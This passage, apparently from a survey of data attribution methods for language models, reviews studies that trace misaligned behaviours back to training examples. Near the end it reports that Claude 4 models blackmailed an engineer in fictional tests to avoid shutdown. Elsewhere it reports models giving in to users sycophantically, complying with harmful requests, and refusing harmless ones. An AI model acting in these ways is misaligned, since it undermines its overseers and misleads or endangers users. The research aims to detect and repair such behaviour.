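*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) suggests why some examples are hard to find. It keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the training text at a time. Redundancy and distractors each lowered the performance of attribution methods. Scoring individual tokens and combining the highest scores in each document improved the results.

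### Agreement between methods

An auditor might take it as confirmation when several methods flag the same examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how often methods agree in this way. They tested 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of five datasets. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods' scores on 1,000 training documents.

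Methods of the same type produced moderately similar rankings on average, but rankings from different types of methods had little in common. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. These patterns were similar across models.

Another test measured how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type. For methods of different types, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings.

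An influence function and simple gradient similarity had almost no rank correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. This is probably because Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule could reverse a ranking. The two methods may have ranked documents in similar orders for some queries and in opposite orders for others, so that the correlations averaged out to near zero. In an audit, the documents that one method ranks as most suspicious could then be the ones the other ranks as least suspicious.

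No models were retrained to check which attribution methods were right. Agreement between two gradient methods is weak confirmation, because they can share the same errors. Agreement between methods of different types is more informative, but an auditor shouldn't clear a training example because the methods disagree about it. Disagreement also lets a dishonest auditor choose which examples to blame, as Schoenegger and Roth warn, so it would be sensible to choose the method before seeing any scores.

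### The largest models tested by retraining

The retraining evidence comes from much smaller models than the largest ones that researchers have scored:

| Study | Largest model | Type of training | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speck and Shepard | GPT-2, 124 million | Pretraining | One sequence replaced |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, about 350 million | Pretraining | All sentences with a property removed |
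| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma, 2 billion | Fine-tuning with adapters | Random subsets removed |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 and Mistral, 7 billion | Fine-tuning with adapters | Only selected examples kept |
| Quirke and colleagues | Deep Ignorance, 7 billion | Fine-tuning with adapters | Highest-scoring tokens removed |

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence scores for a model with 52 billion parameters, about seven times the size of the largest models in the table and about 150 times the size of GPT-2 medium.

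The standard approximations haven't become reliable at the larger model sizes tested. EK-FAC's predictions were weak for GPT-2 and no better than chance for Gemma-2B. Results for models larger than these could be better or worse. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts became more closely related in meaning to the query as models grew, but without retraining, nobody knows whether the scores also became more accurate.

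Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 costs $2.75 million. At that price, testing attribution scores directly in pretraining would cost $550 million, because even a rough linear datamodeling score needs 200 runs. Auditors of large models will have to test their scores on fine-tuning, on smaller models, or on a few data removals large enough for their effects to show up in a handful of runs.

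## Removing the flagged examples from misaligned models

A developer with a misaligned model needs to know whether removing the flagged examples would improve its behaviour. Three studies tested this in 2026 on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Researchers at EleutherAI and at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, caused the misalignment themselves by fine-tuning on bad data. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, examined a harmful behaviour that a public dataset had accidentally caused. Removal helped in all three studies, but by very different amounts.

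### Bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, using LoRA adapters and one pass over the data. They scored each piece with EK-FAC and with gradient cosines, removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 20%, and retrained. They trained twelve models on each version of the data, combining four sets of starting weights with three data orders. As baselines, they removed 20% at random or 20% chosen by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and responses.

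| 20% of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Across twelve models with 440 answers each, the standard error from sampling the answers is about 0.7 points, so the five-point fall is probably real. Results were similar for bad advice about cars and education. Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that training took as many steps as before, made almost no difference.

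Random removal had surprisingly little effect. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 5% of the model's answers were misaligned, so the bad advice raised that rate by at least 40 percentage points. If every example contributed equally, removing a fifth of them would lower the rate by at least eight points.

The explanation is that the training examples are redundant. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on a random 5% of the 5,900 examples, about 295, it was slightly more misaligned than a model trained on all of them. Removing the most influential fifth still leaves 4,720 examples, sixteen times as many as in the random sample.

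The choice of examples matters more when the model is trained on only a few. Models trained on 5% of the data gave misaligned answers between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on which 5% was used. Even the low figure is far above the rate before fine-tuning. A single pass over only 1% of the data had little effect. When that 1% was repeated to match the usual number of training steps, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, and the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

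Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained on each group alone. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential group raised the misalignment rate by 20 points and the least influential group lowered it by 20. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order.

These results suggest that the misalignment rate depends more on the mix of examples than on their number, as in the toy model where training sets one weight to the average of its examples. Suppose the ten groups have evenly spaced effects from +20 to −20 points, and the full model's rate reflects their average, which is zero. The top two groups average +17.8, so the other eight average −4.4. Removing the top fifth should lower the rate by 4.4 points, close to the observed drop of five. This calculation is a rough guide at best, because it also predicts a rise of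 4.4 points from removing the bottom fifth, about half the observed rise.

The most influential examples tend to be blatantly wrong. One tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. The length of an example and the model's loss on it predicted influence poorly. A language model also rated how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. These ratings correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by such ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by EK-FAC did.

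Some of the difference between examples may come from how well they teach bad career advice itself. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice in just under 80% of its answers to career questions, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

### Harmfulness classifiers

Every example in the career dataset was bad, so WildGuard could only rank degrees of badness, a task its developers hadn't designed it for. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with half good advice and half bad. This time, WildGuard scored a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC.

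Yet WildGuard was no better for filtering. The fifth of the data it ranked most harmful was all bad advice, while about 4% of EK-FAC's top fifth was good advice. Retraining without EK-FAC's top fifth still gave slightly less misalignment than retraining without WildGuard's, presumably because the bad examples EK-FAC selected had a stronger effect on the model.

This advantage depends on removing only part of the bad data. After either removal, more than a third of the remaining examples were still bad advice. A developer willing to remove half the dataset could use WildGuard to delete nearly all the bad advice, whereas EK-FAC would probably leave more of it. A classifier is the obvious first choice for openly harmful data.

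Classifiers are less useful when the responsible examples look harmless. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. In one version of the dataset, they removed the fifth of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of a collection of unsafe answers. In another, for comparison, they removed the fifth that a language model judged least safe. They trained three small models on each version, with three random seeds, and attacked them by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

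| Model | All data | Filtered by LLM judge | Filtered by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also beat random removal, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. The removed examples included a disproportionate number of coding errors and simple arithmetic stories, which no safety classifier would flag. Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown these features cause the misalignment.

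They also tested gradient similarity on the insecure-code data of Betley and colleagues, comparing 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched those of the misaligned answers that models gave after training on the insecure code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. Gradient similarity can connect insecure code to harmful answers on other subjects, but how well it does so varies a lot between models.

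### Influential examples differ between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiments on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned after training on the bad advice, and in every case removing the most influential fifth of the training examples gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the least influential fifth.

The models differed in which examples were most influential, though. For the advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Random seeds can't explain much of this, because scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

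Retraining confirmed that different models' influence scores disagree. When Paulo and colleagues filtered Olmo's data using another model's scores, the gap in results between removing the most and least influential examples was generally smaller than with Olmo's own scores. They found the same pattern when they retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from a model in the same family didn't reliably work better than scores from a model in a different family.

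*Follow the Gradient* seems to conflict with this, because its gradient scores all came from a single 600-million-parameter Qwen model and still helped to filter data for Llama and Olmo. But scores from another model can work better than random removal and still be worse than the model's own scores, and Paulo and colleagues also found that they kept some of their value. The datasets differ too. Tulu 3 contains many kinds of text, and scores from different models may agree more on broad differences between those kinds than on which of two pieces of bad career advice is worse.

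An outsider auditing a closed model could therefore use a proxy model to identify suspicious types of data. The auditor would need scores from the closed model itself to choose among similar examples.

### Attribution to an internal concept

The training examples that score highest for influence on a particular answer may share its incidental features rather than its harmful trait. *Concept Influence* describes a fine-tuned model that recommended violent revenge while also mentioning identity checks and speech laws. The groups of training examples with the most influence on this answer were about generic subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

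The proposed solution is to measure a concept inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. If u is this direction and a(x, θ) is the activation for the text x, the behaviour measure becomes

f_u(x, θ) = uᵀ a(x, θ)

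and the influence of training example z is

I_u(z) = −∇f_u(x, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the ordinary influence formula with the gradient of the concept in place of the gradient of an answer's probability. It needs about as much computing as before. *Concept Influence* then derives two cheaper scores through a series of approximations:

1. Ignore the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score becomes −∇f_uᵀ∇L(z).
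2. Split each gradient into two parts with the chain rule. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, then ∇f_u = J_xᵀu and ∇L(z) = J_zᵀ∇_aL(z), where ∇_aL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The score is now −uᵀJ_xJ_zᵀ∇_aL(z).
3. Replace J_xJ_zᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves −uᵀ∇_aL(z).
4. Estimate −∇_aL(z), the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Use the activation for the training answer y minus the activation for the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt. This gives the **Projection Difference**, uᵀ[a(prompt, y) − a(prompt, y′)].
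5. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives the **Vector Filter**, uᵀa(prompt, y).

The last step can change the ranking. Suppose a user asks for a film villain's speech. The training answer has a projection of 5 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own answer would have 4. For an ordinary medical question, the training answer has 3 and the model's own answer would have 0. The Vector Filter ranks the villain's speech higher, by 5 to 3, but the Projection Difference ranks the medical answer higher, by 3 to 1. The medical answer is probably more dangerous to train on, because it differs more from what the model already does.

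The derivation explains why the approximate scores might work, but it doesn't limit their error. Step 3 assumes that a change in the weights affects the test text and the training text in the same simple way, and this assumption has no general justification. Only retraining can show whether the approximations are good enough.

### Results on four datasets

*Concept Influence* tests the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The four datasets contain extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Each is half benign and half bad. The researchers fine-tuned the models on each dataset, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores and retrained. A language model then rated the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and, separately, for sycophancy. The main baseline was ordinary influence functions with EK-FAC.

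For the "evil" trait in Qwen, attribution to the concept worked best on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute did well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. They were less reliable on the mathematics data, where the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the bad examples. Wrong arithmetic doesn't look evil, so its activations may be far from the "evil" direction even if training on it makes a model worse.

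The ranking of methods also depended on the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, both low-compute scores and concept influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so there was none to attribute.

As with the career advice, training on a small selection of the data could have a worse effect than training on all of it. A Qwen model trained on the full insecure-code dataset had an evil score of about 1, while one trained on only the most influential part scored about 10. The benign half of the dataset had apparently been diluting the effect.

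The cheap scores are much faster. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | – |
| Concept influence | 1,170 | 1.0 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 |

The first two times exclude the inverse Hessian calculation, so the real difference is larger. A developer can also compute the faster scores from the original model, and so screen data before fine-tuning on it.

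The next experiment used an unpoisoned dataset of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from using less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

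Removing whole groups of related examples also lowered the evil score. The researchers grouped the opinions by subject using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into recognisable features. Deleting the groups with the most influence on the concept lowered the score more than deleting those chosen by ordinary influence functions, especially when they removed between a quarter and four fifths of the data. Grouping examples this way could help an auditor explain what the harmful ones have in common.

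### An accidental behaviour in Olmo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigates a flaw in the preference training of Olmo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute. The training used about 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Before this training, the seven-billion-parameter version refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the user added a 50-word limit. Formatting instructions had similar effects on other harmful requests, and the problem was worse in the 32-billion-parameter version.

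The researchers found the responsible pairs with a probe, a direction in the model's activations, which they built as follows:

1. Another language model wrote 8,000 harmful requests. The researchers kept the 150 for which only the preference-trained model gave harmful answers, and only when the request included a formatting instruction.
2. For each request, they took the average activation of the earlier model as it processed the later model's harmful answer, and subtracted the average activation for its own refusal.
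3. They averaged the 150 differences to get the probe.
4. For each training pair, they subtracted the activation for the rejected answer from the activation for the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probe.

This closely resembles the Projection Difference, but uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own. As a check, the researchers added the probe to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests more often, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction.

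In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or sexually explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers by grading several candidates against a rubric, which may have rewarded compliance too heavily.

The researchers then changed the dataset, repeated the preference training and tested the new models on 120 requests from real conversations.

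| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from four source models | 84% |

The researchers compared the probe with random removal, a language model that rated the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and LESS, a gradient-based method. The probe reduced misaligned behaviour the most when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the language model and LESS did better at the smallest removal size. Both filtering and swapping made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered its mathematics score.

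The 84% figure needs more caution because it is the best of four results. Twenty language models had written the answers, and Goodfire looked for the four whose accepted answers appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs. Four ways of ranking the pairs produced four different sets of models. The best set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. Removing those models' answers probably also removed far more data than the filtering test, which removed 8% of pairs. If the twenty models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would contain an answer from at least one of any four. Still, the mathematics score did not drop significantly, and removing a source is much easier than removing 30,000 separate pairs.

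In later work, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* uses a model's internal concepts to predict the effects of preference training before it starts. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different behaviours changed. In one test, the researchers planted mentions of goblins in the training data, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. The researchers found the planted data and removed the habit. They only somewhat reduced two behaviours that nobody had planted: inventing web links and flattering users who wrote nonsense about physics.

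### Changing examples instead of deleting them

Swapping the answers in a preference pair should have a larger effect than deleting the pair. Preference training minimises the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and m measures how far training has moved the model towards the accepted answer and away from the rejected one. The gradient of this loss is −(1 − σ(m))∇m, and swapping the answers changes it to σ(m)∇m. At the start of training m = 0, so the two gradients are −½∇m and +½∇m. Deleting the pair removes a push towards the harmful answer. Swapping also adds an equal push away from it, so it initially changes the training update twice as much as deletion does.

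Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deletion with rewriting in ordinary fine-tuning. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the training examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. The main behaviour they studied was declining to answer unanswerable questions. Across four models of one to seven billion parameters, deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting had much larger effects in the intended direction, and worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

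They repeated the comparison for refusing harmful requests, using Olmo 2 7B. Higher scores are better in both columns of the table.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Harmful jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Delete those scored as discouraging refusal | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite those scored as discouraging refusal | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite those scored as encouraging refusal | 0.880 | 0.252 |
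| Rewrite random examples | 0.795 | 0.504 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly discouraged refusal didn't help. Rewriting selected examples as refusals made the model safer on harmful prompts, but also made it refuse many more harmless ones. A developer would have to choose the rewritten answers more carefully.

Rewriting also provides little evidence about what originally caused a behaviour. It was most effective on the examples scored as encouraging refusal, which can hardly have caused the model's failures to refuse. Influence scores can thus identify the examples where rewriting would have the most effect without identifying those that caused the behaviour. For broad traits, Rosser and Lee found that deleting the flagged examples was rarely much better than deleting random ones.

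### The cost of each ranking

Goodfire reports that ranking all 378,000 pairs with the finished probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language-model judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 useful prompts, the researchers had two models answer each of 8,000 requests 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without it. A language model then scored all 3.2 million answers.

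The baseline judge rated 756,000 answers for $500. At the same price per answer, scoring 3.2 million would cost about $2,100, although shorter answers would cost less. The judge could therefore be cheaper overall for a single audit. The probe is still cheaper than the gradient method, which used the same 150 prompts. An auditor who already has examples of the bad behaviour could avoid most of this expense.

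Gradient methods can also be much cheaper than the one Goodfire tested. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients for all 939,343 Tulu examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, which would cost around $20 at the hourly price Goodfire used. They did this by using a very small model, ignoring the curvature and computing gradients for only the last four blocks of layers.

### Which axioms these scores satisfy

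EK-FAC influence is linear, like the leave-one-out score it estimates, but it satisfies the null player and symmetry axioms only as far as its estimates are accurate. The same is true of concept influence if the behaviour measure is the activation along u.

The projection scores depend on how the model represents a text and don't estimate the effect of removing that text from the training data. The Vector Filter can give a high score to an example that only repeats what the model already does, so it fails the null player axiom. Two examples with the same effect but different wording can get different scores, so the filter also fails symmetry, though exact copies score the same.

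| Score | Efficiency | Null player | Symmetry | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence | No | Approximately | Approximately | Yes |
| Concept influence | No | Approximately | Approximately | Yes, in u |
| Gradient cosine | No | No | Copies only | For rankings |
| Projection Difference and Vector Filter | No | No | Copies only | Yes, in u |
| Goodfire's averaged probe | No | No | Copies only | For rankings |
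| WildGuard | No | No | Copies only | No |

"For rankings" means that the score puts the examples in the same order as a linear score would, though it isn't linear itself. A cosine divides by the length of the behaviour's gradient or of the probe, which is the same for every training example and so doesn't affect the order. The probe variant that produced the 84% reduction takes a maximum over 150 comparisons, so it isn't linear even in this sense, and it fails all four axioms.

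The three studies relied on retraining, and none used the axioms to choose or defend a score. Paulo and colleagues and Goodfire don't discuss Shapley values, and *Concept Influence* mentions them only to say that they take too much computation. By contrast, almost all of the literature justifies the Shapley value by its axioms, as Wang and colleagues observe in their work on In-Run Data Shapley.

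## Behaviours that no small set of examples explains

Removing flagged examples works best when a behaviour comes from a distinct part of the training data, like the preference pairs that taught Olmo 2 to comply with harmful requests. Many of a model's traits seem to have no such source. Rosser and Lee tried several attribution methods on a dataset with a known bad half and then on an ordinary assistant dataset. The best methods removed nearly all the misalignment from the bad half but hardly changed most of the traits from the assistant dataset.

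### Filtering a dataset with a known bad half

For the control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed half the examples, retrained and measured again. They chose the examples to remove in several ways:

- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence.
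- A probe scored each text along a direction in the model's activations that separates answers with the behaviour from answers without it.
- An activation method compared how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on a training text with how it had changed them on test questions.
- A language-model judge read every example.

| Half removed | Risky advice left, out of 6,000 | Misaligned answers |
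|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| All the risky advice | 0 | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is about one standard error. The activation method left more risky advice in the data than EK-FAC did, but the model trained on the remaining data gave half as many misaligned answers. The activation method may have removed the more harmful examples, or the difference may come partly from chance variation between training runs. The judge's success fits the earlier results for harmfulness classifiers on openly bad data.

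### Filtering an assistant dataset

For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee started from the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it stood after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the data that Olmo's developers used for supervised fine-tuning. They studied seven traits that became stronger:

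- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests.

Removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest for a trait was generally no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% rarely did much better. Refusal was the main exception, and the probe and the judge worked best for it. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model retrained for that test had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the original model on the other traits too.

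Removing 2,500 flagged examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. This is especially surprising because only 50 training examples, about 0.2%, contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also removed the bold markers from the training text, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

They then trained some models only on coding problems and others only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the traits still appeared, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase. When they added the quarter of the data ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems, refusal returned. Since removing these examples also weakened refusal, this is good evidence that they cause it.

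For the other traits, the whole dataset is redundant, much like the three copies in the six-example dataset. The value function v(S) is nearly the same for many large and very different subsets. Suppose fine-tuning raises a trait by 50 percentage points and all 25,000 examples are interchangeable. Each example then has a Shapley value of 0.002 points, by symmetry and efficiency. Those scores would be correct, but they would not help the developer choose which examples to delete first.

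### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these traits through a weak signal spread across so many examples that filtering can't remove it. Or the mid-trained model may already have the traits as part of one or more assistant personas, so that training on almost any assistant-like data brings them out together.

Some of Rosser and Lee's evidence favours the persona explanation. Mid-training had already included an instruction dataset that Olmo's developers later reused for fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", as it often started anyway, several traits rose to the fine-tuned model's level. A gap remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings, the same three traits that coding data had produced weakly or not at all. They suspect that fine-tuning did teach refusal and validation. But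 filtering failed to remove validation, so a trait that fine-tuning taught can still be hard to filter out.

They also started from the model before mid-training and trained it four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject reproduced the traits less fully. These results are what one would expect if mid-training had supplied much of the persona, though they repeated the filtering for only two traits.

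If the persona explanation is right, an auditor who examines only the fine-tuning data will attribute to it traits the model already had. This is again the problem of choosing a baseline. To check whether a trait was already there, the auditor can try to elicit it from the earlier model with different prompts, or fine-tune that model on unrelated data and see whether the trait appears.

The small scale of the experiment limits how far these results apply. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers were usable replies from an assistant, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published Olmo 3. Part of the measured rise in each trait may come from the model staying in the assistant role more often. Training all the weights on a hundred times as much data might teach traits that this smaller run only elicits. With 100 questions per trait, the experiment could easily miss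 modest effects of filtering.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Full-scale preference training provides a clearer example of a signal spread across the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions, had the user object to each correct answer, and measured how often the model switched to a wrong one. For the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training.

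The training data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs had more than one turn. A search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the assistant didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Accepted answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones did.

The cause seems to be the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, the accepted answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with answers from 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation among the trained models.

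They then ranked the pairs with Goodfire's probe method, which had worked well on Olmo 2. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce the behaviour. About 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce it at full strength, so a developer could delete over 70% of the preference data and see no improvement.

An auditor could do better here by treating the models that wrote the answers as the players and regenerating the answers with different models. Swapping the labels is a good way to test the cause, but it doesn't fix the problem well because it also trains the model to prefer a weaker model's writing. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the answers.

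By contrast, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already established much of the behaviour on three other sycophancy benchmarks, and that preference training often had little or no further effect. "Sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and giving in to an objection may have a different source from agreeing with a user's opinion. An auditor who uses only one benchmark could therefore blame the wrong stage.

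### What reweighting scores leave out

The experiments of Luo and colleagues suggest that an attribution method can flag the right examples even when deleting them fails. Rewriting the 2.5% of examples they had selected worked much better than deleting them or doubling their weight. They kept the order of the data fixed when they retrained, so reshuffling can't explain the difference. They also tried other weights and found no consistent relationship between weight and behaviour.

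The one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 originally declined 35.4% of unanswerable questions. This rose to 38.5% when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples to decline, and to 43.0% when they rewrote the examples that EK-FAC had ranked as most encouraging. Rewriting examples to answer instead lowered the rate.

In their tests on harmful requests, the advantage of choosing examples by influence rather than at random varied by benchmark. They rewrote the examples ranked as encouraging refusal so that the answers complied. On one benchmark, this lowered the model's safety score from 0.841 to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another, the score fell from 0.792 to 0.334, but rewriting random examples lowered it almost as far, to 0.346.

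Like swapping the answers in a preference pair, rewriting an answer adds a push in the opposite direction as well as removing the original one. In ordinary fine-tuning, the advantage over deletion can be much larger. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the model gives probability p to the one in the training data. The original push has strength 1 − p and the new one has strength p, so

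change from rewriting = (1 − p) + p = 1

If p is 0.95, rewriting changes the gradient by 1 and deletion changes it by only 0.05. Deleting an example that the model has already fitted can therefore do almost nothing, even when rewriting it would be very effective. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores after rewriting the examples to decline, those that had scored as discouraging the behaviour now scored as encouraging it.

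Leave-one-out scores, semivalues and influence functions all measure the effect of changing an example's weight, so a low score doesn't show that rewriting the example would have little effect. Even the null player axiom applies only to adding and removing examples, so replacing a null player's answer with a better one could still improve the model's behaviour considerably.

An auditor who plans to rewrite data can instead treat the proposed edits as the players. Then v(S) is the behaviour of a model trained after making only the edits in S, and the Shapley values divide the total effect among the edits. Koh and Liang's formula for replacing an example gives a first estimate without retraining. But rewriting doesn't always work, as the failed attempt to remove bold formatting from Olmo shows.

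### A gap in safety training

Sometimes the best explanation for a behaviour is that the developer left something out of the training data. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three hypotheses:

- Safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
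- Training for other abilities had generalised badly.
- Safety training had not covered situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened largely because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations, while in the blackmail scenario the model acts on its own using tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model was partly playing a character from a story instead of the one that safety training had shaped.

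Training a model on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour in test scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers in those conversations to fit its intended values, the rate fell only to 19%.

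These results fit the gap hypothesis, but good training data might suppress blackmail whatever caused it. The main evidence against the rival hypotheses is that models, including a baseline trained without the special documents, became better aligned during reinforcement learning. If safety training had been rewarding blackmail, more of that training should have made the models worse. But this experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about training for other abilities. A more direct test would train matched models with and without the environments for coding and other tasks.

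Here v(S) is well defined for every subset of the existing data, but none of those subsets contains the missing data, so no existing example's score can show what is missing. The existing safety data may even have reduced blackmail, but not by enough, and its scores would then be negative.

The auditor can instead propose a set of new examples G and measure

v(D ∪ G) − v(D)

Auditors should compare the effect of adding the candidate examples with the effect of adding the same number of neutral examples. If there are several candidate sets, they can treat each set as a player in a cooperative game, with the model trained on D as the baseline. Many different additions might fix the behaviour, and nobody supplied the missing data, so this method is better suited to choosing a repair than to assigning responsibility.

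The tests should also differ from the new examples. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them.

### Persona features from pretraining

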